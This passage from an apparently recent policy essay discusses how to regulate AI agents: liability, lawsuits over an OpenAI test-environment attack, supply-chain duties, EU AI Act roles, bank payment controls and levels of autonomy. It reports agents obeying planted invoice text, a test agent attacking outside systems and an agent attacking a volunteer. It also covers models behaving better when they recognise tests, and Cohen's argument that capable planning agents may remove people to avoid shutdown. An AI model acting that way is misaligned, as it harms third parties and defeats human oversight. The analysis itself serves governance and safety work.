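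In practice, duties to achieve a result become duties of due diligence, so they do not avoid this argument altogether, even though the company either achieved the result or did not. Reed and colleagues give two reasons. Regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed official guidance will only have to fix the problem for the future. Even good governance also cannot remove a risk entirely, so a heavy fine for one isolated failure is hard to justify. The resulting standard is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

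In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat. The regulator closed the case the next year without a penalty, after Snap produced a fuller risk assessment.

Leniency of this kind is sensible when a careful company has bad luck. But suppose two companies' agents each leak a customer file, and only one company had tested its agent and followed the guidance. The regulator can find both in breach from the leaks, but to set the penalties it has to judge how good the testing was, which takes the same scarce expertise as judging a hazard analysis. Reed and colleagues report that, as of July 2026, none of the British regulators they studied had final guidance on autonomous AI, so a company could not be sure what diligence required.

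MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that companies asked the DRCF for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. A regulator could use these levels to decide how lenient to be. A company that lets an agent pay strangers without approval could face a near-absolute duty, while one that reviews every payment could defend itself by showing diligence.

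### What a court would decide about OpenAI

California's lawsuit of November 2026 tests liability for an incident far below the catastrophe thresholds. Neither the unfair competition law nor the law of public nuisance requires the state to prove 50 injuries or $1 billion of damage, so the suit works much like liability for a near miss. The attorney general can also act for the public, which reduces the problem of victims who never sue. Smalley (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost.

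On the state's deception claim, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's assurances about its experiments were specific enough to mislead people, or only expressed good intentions. It would also need evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time. A company can reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less, which limits their value as a safety rule.

The unfairness claim is more directly about safety. California's Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used an environment with exploitable flaws to test models it knew were dangerous, and says the company deliberately removed safeguards for its experiments. OpenAI could reply that nobody can measure what a model can do while its safeguards block the attempt. That is a good reason to remove them, but removing them makes a secure test environment more important, so the case may depend on how the company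 built and monitored that environment.

The public nuisance claim is probably the most uncertain. The state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, and one attack on one company does not obviously qualify. California argues that the danger continues and extends to any computer connected to the internet. The state's courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 a California judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers for lack of proof that their marketing had caused the harm. If the state wins, the judge would have to specify how OpenAI must run its experiments, so a case about a bad outcome could end with a process rule for one company.

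PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit that includes claims of negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law that California used. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, so a court may dismiss the case before considering safety.

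### The federal inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is still collecting evidence. Its investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

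The agency's authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The unfairness test could cover an agent that attacks strangers' computers, since the victims had no chance to avoid the attack. But a court would have to accept that the victims count as consumers even though they never bought anything from the developer.

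The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. Even if it wins a case, it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. It can instead obtain an order that sets conditions on the company's conduct, and each later breach of that order can cost the company more than $50,000. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

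## Which company in the supply chain the rule should bind

California could easily choose whom to sue over the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents and run the test. A legal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) puts agents that one firm builds and deploys in their own category. Its second category covers agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known. The furniture maker's purchasing agent belongs in this second category, so a legislator has to decide which company must obey the rule. A duty to prevent thefts achieves little if it binds a company that cannot see the payment or cannot stop it.

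### Five companies and one payment

Suppose the furniture maker bought its agent from a software firm, the agent builder. The builder connected another company's model to email and payment tools and runs the result on rented servers. When the agent sends €40,000 to the thief, five companies might have prevented it:

| Company | What it knows | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model obeys planted text in tests, but little about each customer's business | It can retrain the model or cut off a customer |
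| Agent builder | Which tools the agent has, but little about how the model was trained | It can remove a tool or require approval for payments |
| Furniture maker | Its suppliers and usual prices, but not the model's weaknesses | It can cap payments or switch the agent off |
| Cloud host | Who rents the servers and how heavily they use them, but usually not for what | It can shut the servers down |
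| Bank | The payer, the account and the amount, but not the reason for the payment | It can delay or refuse the payment |

Most regulation binds the company that uses the technology, here the furniture maker. Reed and colleagues say that company may not know about a risk its suppliers created, because the suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not have noticed it, or it may appear only when their products are combined. For example, a model that follows instructions on web pages is fairly harmless in a chatbot, and a payment tool is fairly harmless when a person operates it, but the two may be dangerous together. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on any one company makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls.

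Binding only one company also wastes the others' ability to prevent harm. Suppose 10,000 firms use agents built on the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing €40,000 to planted text, an expected loss of €400 a year. The developer could halve the risk for €1 million a year, which would save the firms €2 million a year in total. If the law binds only deployers, no single firm will spend €1 million to save itself €200. The firms could share the cost by paying more for a safer model, but only if they could tell that it was safer. If the law binds only the developer, it misses a cheaper remedy, the payment cap, because the developer doesn't know what each firm normally spends on boxes.

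Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer mainly responsible but give its suppliers duties based on what they know and can prevent. Each company might then blame another. A law can reduce this risk by letting the victim claim the full amount from any responsible company and leaving the companies to split the cost. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, does this for people harmed by defective products, including software. It does not cover a business that has only lost money, so it would not help the furniture maker or its unpaid supplier.

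A regulator can also reach suppliers through their customers' contracts. Britain's FCA requires financial firms that outsource important functions to make the supplier promise certain things, such as disclosing developments that could affect the service and giving the regulator access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. They expect AI companies to resist similar promises about agents, whose main risk is hard to predict.

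### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act divides duties among three roles. Model developers must document their models and inform the companies that build on them, and developers of the largest models must also manage systemic risks. Agent builders, which the Act calls providers of AI systems, are responsible for the design of high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the builder's instructions and monitor the system. British regulators divide the work similarly, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, with developers helping with monitoring and emergency controls, builders adapting these to the setting, and deployers overseeing the agent while it runs. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, argues that developers bear particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources.

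This arrangement depends on information passing down the supply chain. Gardhouse and colleagues find that an agent builder needs detailed knowledge of the model to help people detect its failures, but that the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough. Developers also can't foresee every risk that arises when someone connects their model to particular tools.

The problem gets worse when a company changes roles. If the furniture maker also used its agent to sort job applications, it could become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with duties that include checking the quality of training data it has never seen. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) call compliance almost impossible for such a company, because lawmakers had dropped model developers from the duty to cooperate with it. An amendment adopted in June 2026 helps somewhat by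 requiring the original provider to share technical documents and known failure modes, and to give access for testing. But this duty falls on the provider of the original system, so it may not cover a company that supplied only the model. It also does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Under the EU AI Act, agent builders have the lightest duties relative to their influence. They decide which tools an agent gets and how long it works alone, but connecting a model to tools generally doesn't count as modifying it, so the rules for model developers don't apply to them. If the agent also isn't high-risk, few of the Act's other duties apply. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) adds that only model developers have to address deliberate misuse, while agent builders have general cybersecurity duties. No one is clearly required to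 address harm caused by interactions between agents that each behave acceptably on their own.

Hacker and Holweg consider a new category for "base agents", general-purpose agents that many other companies adapt. One of their examples is a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on computers worldwide. It could do enormous damage, but it fits none of the Act's high-risk areas, and its model might be too small to count as a systemic risk. Binding its builder would address the danger once instead of separately at every deployer. The main argument against a new category is that most of an agent's abilities come from the model, which the Act already covers. That argument is reasonable when the agent is a thin layer of software around a very large model, but weaker when the builder gives a small model permission to change millions of computers.

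Enforcement is also divided when different companies make the model and the agent. The EU's AI Office then supervises the model and a national authority generally supervises the agent, so each might hold half of the evidence about a failure. When one company makes both, the AI Office supervises both. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends that providers begin with an inventory of everything the agent does, the data and systems it connects to, and the people it affects. An investigator could also use this inventory to see which other companies to question.

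### Binding the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models rather than individual models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Spending determines only which companies are covered. Their duties could range from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants, and could apply to all of a company's risky activities.

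Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug manufacturers. A pill does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI developers are more like banks. Some dangers, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging a security system, do not come from any single model. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and the other is a weak model that has it.

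The approach also avoids some awkward definitions. A law that applies to each new model must define when a modified model becomes new, and a law with a compute threshold must specify whether failed training runs count. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it finds in any of its models. This would include the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, because coverage would depend on Anthropic's spending.

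California and New York already combine a revenue test with a compute threshold. A spending test would also catch a developer that has raised billions from investors but has hardly any sales. The US executive branch is considering another design, a self-regulatory organisation for AI. In the version a Lawfare article describes, its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

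A developer might try to avoid the threshold by splitting $1.5 billion of research between two subsidiaries. This is the easier objection to answer, because banking law already counts companies under common control together, and a regulator watching five to ten American firms would probably notice the split.

Small firms with capable models are a harder problem. If a training run costs $500 million today and the compute needed for the same ability keeps falling sixfold a year, another firm could match the result in two years for about $14 million, far below the $1 billion line, even if computing gets no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but they admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models elsewhere. They worry that strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal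 liberty, and they suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

The proposal also leaves out companies that only build or deploy agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan have some reason to be wary of regulating every user. A bill that Texas lawmakers considered in 2025 might have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also favours rules on developers and inputs, partly because a highly autonomous agent may serve many users or have instructions too vague for it to count as anyone's tool. Leicht accepts that some scams will result. This choice is defensible for a law about catastrophes, but the furniture maker's supplier would need some other law to get its €40,000.

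### Cloud hosts, identifiers and banks

That other law could bind an intermediary, a company the agent has to go through. Cloud hosts are the usual suggestion for large training runs, since they can check who is renting thousands of chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers and report large training runs. Running an agent is much harder to spot because it can take far fewer chips. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second does that in just over eight minutes, so a firm could run a hundred such tasks a day on one rented chip. A cloud host is therefore better placed to shut down a reported agent than to find one itself. Gardhouse and colleagues note that European authorities can also ask third parties to restrict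 the interfaces through which people reach an AI system.

To enforce a rule, somebody first has to know whose agent it is. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The volunteer did not know who was running the agent. According to the article quoted in Marginal Revolution, the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations and rivers, but always through human officeholders who could be found and questioned.

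An identifier that outsiders can check would work like a car's number plate. Visa and Mastercard have introduced schemes that help shops recognise approved shopping agents. A criminal has no reason to register, so the duty would have to fall partly on those who deal with agents. For example, a bank could refuse payments from unidentified agents.

The bank is the last company that can stop the €40,000 payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. The check would probably catch a thief who used the supplier's name with a different account. But the payer can ignore the warning, and an agent already acting on the thief's text may well send the payment anyway. If the bank can tell that an agent sent a mismatched payment, a rule could require it to hold the payment until a person confirms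 it.

A rule could also bind the thief's bank. Since October 2024, Britain has required the sending and receiving banks to each pay half the cost of reimbursing many fraud victims, up to £85,000 per claim. This gives the receiving bank, the only company here that has the thief as a customer, a reason to look for accounts that thieves use. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses that a fraudster has deceived, but it may not cover them if the fraudster deceived their AI agent instead.

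### When a supplier becomes critical

Financial regulators have put some technology suppliers under direct supervision because many banks depend on the same few. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 critical suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and practise handling incidents. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year.

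These regimes mainly aim to keep services running. A model that runs without interruption but sends one firm's money to a thief would not meet the UK test, although the same fault at fifty banks might. Reed and colleagues also warn that foreign governments may object to British supervision of their companies, and that suppliers could face contradictory demands if every country supervises foreign companies in this way. Regulators may lack the expertise to work out how a fault could spread, so they suggest making the major AI providers do that analysis. The German banks' risk models are a reason to have someone other than the providers check the results.

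### Models that anyone can download

Control becomes harder when a developer releases a model for anyone to download. The developer can test the model and filter its training data before release, but afterwards it cannot cut off a customer, correct every copy or see how people use them. A regulator that orders a recall can stop official downloads but cannot retrieve copies from private computers.

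An open model narrows the split between knowledge and control, because a deployer can examine and change it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the AI Act's separation of provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes such a model, adds the software that lets it act in a loop, and connects it to a live database. The deployer is then also the agent builder. Binding the deployer makes sense if it is a bank with its own engineers, but a furniture maker that downloads a free agent has the same control without the expertise to use it, and may have no supplier to ask for help.

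Rules on large developers do not bind someone who modifies a downloaded model at home. Cloud checks are also easy to avoid, because a 100-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on a single H100 chip, which a company can buy and keep in its office. Critical-supplier regimes may have no supplier to supervise if fifty banks run the same open model on their own servers. The banks no longer depend on one company to keep the model working, but they still share its faults.

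Banks can apply the same payment checks whichever model an agent uses, because a thief still needs an account to receive the money. Those checks don't stop an agent that runs on its owner's computer and breaks into other people's systems without making a payment.

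## Which targets keep their meaning as agents gain autonomy

A bank's checks work just as well when nobody is supervising the agent, but many other controls do not. For example, a rule that relies on someone reading each invoice achieves little once people stop reading the invoices. The best place for a rule therefore depends partly on how much autonomy companies give their agents.

### How much autonomy agents had in 2026

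Agents increasingly use tools that take action, such as editing a file or sending an email. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that action tools rose from 27% of use to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The rest were tools for reading and analysis. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads, but payments were a fast-growing area with higher stakes. Stein estimated use from downloads, which leave out companies' private tools and don't show whether an agent ever ran the tool.

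Human supervision of these actions is harder to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, which is an upper bound because the AI classifier sometimes registered human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions (8,000 per million) seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where supervision presumably matters more.

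In Claude Code, a typical stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Claude Code has since stopped asking for approval by default, so these figures probably understate its current autonomy.

Company surveys differ widely on how much agents are allowed to do. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers limited agents to looking things up. But *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. The surveys covered different companies and different kinds of work, so they could both be right. The 56% figure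 was down from 75% a month earlier, a fall so fast that a change in who answered may explain part of it.

EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* covers a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. In the survey, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve important business decisions, while 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. EY, a consultancy, advises companies on such matters, but even if the true figure were several times higher than 6%, many organisations would be delegating decisions without being able to follow what happens next.

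### The purchasing agent at each step

The four tests for a target are whether the regulator can measure it, whether it tracks harm, whether the regulated company controls it and whether the signal comes in time. The table applies them to a case where money is stolen through a planted invoice and lists the first test each rule fails.

| Rule | Step 1: a person approves each action | Step 2: a person approves risky actions | Step 3: a person reviews afterwards | Step 4: the agent runs continuously and delegates |
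|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: duties above a compute threshold | Tracks harm | Tracks harm | Tracks harm | Tracks harm |
| Access: a payee list and caps, enforced by the bank | None | None | None | Control, if another firm's agent pays |
| Process: a fraud-control plan | Measurement, unless someone tests the approvers | Tracks harm, if the plan overlooks a risky action | Timing | Control |
| Outcome: a penalty for each theft | Timing, but for one payment | Timing, but for one payment | Timing, for a day's payments | Timing, for every payment until someone notices |

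The compute threshold fails in the same way at every level of autonomy, because it does not measure human oversight. Two agents built on the same model have the same training compute, even if a person checks every payment the first agent makes and nobody checks the second agent's payments.

At step 1, the fraud-control plan relies mostly on the approver's attention, and a list of approvals is poor evidence that the approver was paying attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people approving actions one at a time let through 96 (40%) of the 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task. Anthropic's testers did much worse with planted commands, but they saw only one per session. Each participant in the 2026 experiment saw seven overreaching actions, which may have kept participants alert.

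*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if the approver signs everything, the agent is in practice at a higher step of autonomy than its settings suggest. Like IMDA, the paper recommends tracking how reviewers respond. It adds that testers can plant wrong but harmless proposals and block them before they take effect. A regulator can use these results to measure how much control reviewers actually exercise. The law also has to specify whether one approval may cover later actions, a product feature that Staufer and colleagues record.

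Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action, because that creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather lawmakers focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the experiments on approval support its advice.

At step 2, the furniture maker must decide in advance which actions are risky. Suppose its plan covers payments and logins but not changes to supplier records. The agent can then enter the thief's account number without asking, and the approver sees what looks like an ordinary payment to a familiar supplier. The firm loses the money even though it followed its plan. An agent may also stop to ask on its own, and Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is a useful safeguard, but it depends on how the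 developer trained the agent, which the furniture maker does not control.

The bank's limits don't depend on anyone paying attention. *APort Vault* (2026) tested payment agents with software outside the model that checked each transfer against a policy. None of the 69,297 outcomes was a transfer that the policy forbade. If the trials had been independent, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 0.004%. But a single session produced almost half of the outcomes at three of the benchmark's levels, so the true upper bound is higher.

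A perfectly enforced policy can still be a bad one. In the permissions experiment, people who wrote their own rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. The initial sample had only 16 rule-writers, but the result is a reason for banks to offer a strict default instead of a blank form. The access row also looks good partly because theft requires a payment. If the harm is a leak of a supplier's details, an access rule may fail to track it from step 2, when the agent can read the details and send an email without approval.

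At step 3, the plan and the penalty both come too late for the first theft, and the possible loss depends on how quickly someone reacts:

largest loss = payments per day × days until someone stops the agent × cap per payment.

The furniture maker's agent makes about ten payments per working day, with a cap of €2,000 each. If a reviewer reads the log the next morning, the firm can lose €20,000. If nobody reads it for a month, the firm can lose €400,000. A total cap of €4,000 a day would limit these losses to €4,000 and about €80,000. An access rule can therefore make up for slow review, although the firm still has to review the log eventually.

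*Agent Reliability Profiles* also suggests measuring how long a person takes to respond to an alert and regain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. These measurements give regulators a process target that remains meaningful after people stop approving payments.

At step 4, the purchasing agent may hire another company's payment agent, which pays from that company's account. The furniture maker's caps don't apply to that account, and its plan doesn't cover the other company's staff. The plan can also become outdated without any new software, because an agent's behaviour may shift as it accumulates interactions. Reed and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift", a term they take from Nannini and colleagues.

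### The case against building some agents at all

After a theft, the furniture maker can switch off its agent, pay the supplier and add a control. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, are concerned with agents that people might not be able to switch off. They focus on long-term planning agents, which choose between plans according to how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. The argument has five steps:

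1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind can pursue its goal better if it removes people who might interrupt it.
2. If it recognises a test, it has a reason to behave well, because misbehaviour would prevent its release.
3. A good test result therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe, and giving it a real chance to escape would be too dangerous.
4. Nobody has another reliable way to show that it is safe.
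5. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The first step is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a reward that people control. People might one day withhold the reward, but an agent that seized control of it could set it to the maximum. The agent would then benefit from stopping anyone who might interfere.

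In an interview with the Center for AI Policy recorded in September 2024, Cohen lists the assumptions behind a more formal version of this argument. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when the benefit justifies it. It must also consider it possible that it would benefit from tampering with its reward, and be able to test this easily. The agent must also be able to escape. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption will fail. An agent can understand what people want and still maximise its reward, so it is not enough to reply that the agent would know what we meant.

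Cohen said at the time that language models were technically reinforcement learners but rather weak ones, because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so this is less reassuring now. The Hugging Face attack supports only a milder form of the first step, because it looks more like cheating on a test than trying to gain lasting control over people.

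Later evidence supports the second step, since models now recognise many tests and sometimes behave better in them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that an agent could behave harmlessly until a certain date, or misbehave only when its supervisors are not paying attention. Cohen expects more realistic tests to work until an agent recognises them as tests, when years of encouraging results would no longer be relevant. That prediction is hard to check in advance. But even on Cohen's view, a bad result is still informative, because an agent that tries to escape from a test has shown that it isn't safe.

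The fourth step may become outdated. Boddy and Joseph propose an agency score that measures an agent's internal activity. Their method would also adjust that activity, so that a company could, for example, make an agent less persistent without making it less intelligent. They have not yet shown that this works.

Developers could also build systems that the argument does not cover. Cohen would exempt models that purely imitate people. In one of Cohen's designs, an agent works in a sealed room with one person and is rewarded only for what happens before the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside. A purchasing agent could not work this way because it has to send emails. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has since suggested "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. Such a system could advise the furniture maker on suppliers but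 not pay them.

The last step is the hardest to put into practice. The furniture maker's agent would count as a long-term planning agent if it were told to minimise the cost of boxes over a year. Only the words "sufficiently capable" separate it from a dangerous one, so the law needs a measure of capability. Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources and training needed to produce them. Cohen calls compute a crude measure and accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless systems. Any fixed threshold would become less effective each year as training methods improved.

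*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* argues that training compute also misses the ability an agent gains by using more compute while it runs. The paper proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate, which fits the purchasing agent much better, as the table suggests. But a user can often change an agent's autonomy with one setting after the model is built, so a rule on settings comes too late if the model is capable of escaping human control.

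The table would look different for such an agent. The agent might break through access limits, and it could recognise the tests that a company's plan relies on. A penalty would come only after a harm that nobody could repair. An input rule still tracks the danger only roughly, but it gives a signal in time to act. How much weight that timing deserves depends on how likely the first step is, and researchers disagree widely about that.

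Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. A ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe AI.

### Agency law as a model

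Noam Kolt, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, has studied a less drastic approach in *Governing AI Agents* (2026). The paper starts from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and from the economics of that relationship. Because software is not a legal person and so can't be an agent in this sense, Kolt uses agency law as a model for new rules.

The case for this approach is that firms have long faced the same problem with human employees. A firm that employs a buyer can't watch every decision, and the buyer usually knows more about each deal. Agency law requires the buyer to stay within the authority the firm has given, to be loyal and to take reasonable care. It makes the firm liable for harm the buyer does within that authority, and for harm caused by the firm's own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the buyer. Similar rules for AI would not need a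 definition of dangerous capability. A court could ask whether the furniture maker had authorised payments to new accounts and whether it had supervised the agent properly.

But employers also rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt finds problems with all of them. A bonus won't motivate an AI agent unless someone has programmed it to value money, and an agent that pursued money for itself would have a conflict of interest with its user. Many failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

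Penalties have a similar problem, because an agent does not by default fear fines, prison or a bad reputation. Dismissal still works in principle, but switching off an agent can be expensive once a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

Kolt's objections are convincing for penalties aimed at the agent, but a fine on the furniture maker still affects people who care about money. The fine changes the agent's behaviour only if those people respond by adding a cap, testing the agent or buying a better one. Outcome rules therefore still have a purpose for highly autonomous agents, provided the company has access to some effective control.

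Copying agency law too closely would weaken that incentive. A principal's liability can depend on how much control it has over the agent, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. Kolt would instead assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Kolt also doubts that liability for unpredictable agents should be limited to foreseeable harm. Removing that limit would help victims, but it would make a careful firm pay for accidents it could not have anticipated.

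Speed and scale weaken monitoring the most. Companies use AI agents because the agents work faster than people, but people would have to check that work. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways, and even a perfect monitor can only detect a problem. Stopping the agent requires something else. In some respects, though, software is easier to supervise than staff. It can record everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible with an employee.

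Kolt's own programme has three parts:

- Inclusivity means that an agent should take account of people other than its user. If one company supplies both the furniture maker's agent and the supplier's agent, for example, it needs a policy on how they may negotiate with each other.
- Visibility means identifiers that show when an agent is involved, logs, real-time tracking and more access for outside auditors.
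- Liability covers the companies that design, deploy and supervise agents, according to what each could have done.

On the four tests, visibility mainly improves measurement, and liability puts pressure on companies that have control. The programme does less about timing, because logs and lawsuits come after the action, and real-time tracking helps only if a person or system can intervene. It would therefore also need limits such as the bank's caps. Kolt's two proposals are compatible if they apply to different agents, since identifiers and liability are useful as long as people can still stop an agent and learn from its failure.

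### Speed, sub-agents and shared models

Having people review every payment becomes impractical at scale. A payment company that handles ten million agent payments a month has about 333,000 a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can check 960 in eight hours, so the company would need about 350 reviewers every day. It would need only three if they reviewed just the payments flagged by a policy, and the policy flagged 0.7% of them, roughly the share of calls that the policy in *APort Vault* denied. The share in ordinary business could be quite different, but letting a fixed rule handle routine payments would still save a lot of work.

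Stopping a fault is harder than staffing the review. The same company handles about 230 payments a minute, so if it took 45 minutes to react, as long as Knight Capital's error lasted, more than 10,000 payments would go through. The law could require the system to pause itself after a set number of unusual payments, and a regulator could test that in advance. A legal duty to "intervene promptly" would not be precise enough.

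Delegation also creates a problem because limits may not pass from one agent to the next. If the purchasing agent creates ten sub-agents, each with its own daily cap of €4,000, the firm's real cap is €40,000 a day. The bank can prevent this by applying the cap to the account, whichever agent uses it. Under agency law, an agent generally can't appoint a sub-agent without the principal's consent, except in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. The furniture maker could apply this rule to software by stating in advance which agents its own may hire. Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that hired it or to the human principal as well. Reporting to both seems safer, since the agent that hired it may be the one that failed.

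An agent can also use a person as its sub-agent, as in the earlier example where it emails the accounts department to get a supplier's bank details changed. Kolt cites this kind of workaround and a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Access limits on software therefore need matching rules for staff, such as a ban on changing a supplier's account based on an email alone.

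A companion to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) begins its principles for managing agents with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. These all become more important when agents delegate to sub-agents, because a firm can't restrict or audit a sub-agent it can't identify.

Shared models are the hardest problem for a rule that binds each company separately. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €40,000 to planted text, the expected loss is €4 million a year whether or not the agents fail together:

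| | Agents fail independently | All agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year | About 100 thefts, €4 million | No thefts |
| One year in a hundred | Somewhat more than 100 thefts | 10,000 thefts, €400 million |

If the agents fail independently, regulators can learn from the hundred thefts in a typical year. If they all fail together, decades pass on average without a theft, and then thousands of firms are robbed at once. Until then, even a regulator with data from all 10,000 firms might mistake one shared model's clean record for 10,000 separate pieces of evidence. The real situation lies between the two columns, because firms share models but have different tools and suppliers.

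Stein warns that a single bad update to a widely used model could cause related failures across the financial system, and that agents withdrawing money at the same time could cause something like a bank run, but notes that these collective dangers are still mostly theoretical. Access rules reduce the damage without anyone having to predict the cause. If every firm in the example had a total cap of €4,000 a day and noticed the theft the next morning, the loss would be at most €40 million instead of €400 million.

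A process rule for the developer could do more to prevent it. If the developer had to release an update to 1% of customers first and wait a few days, an immediate fault would reach only about 100 firms. A fault that appears only when a thief discovers the wording that triggers it could still affect everyone later. To know where that would matter, authorities need to see which payment tools agents use and how many firms depend on each model. Stein tracked the tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, but a regulator can't tell from public downloads which model a firm's agent uses, and would have to ask the firms or their suppliers.
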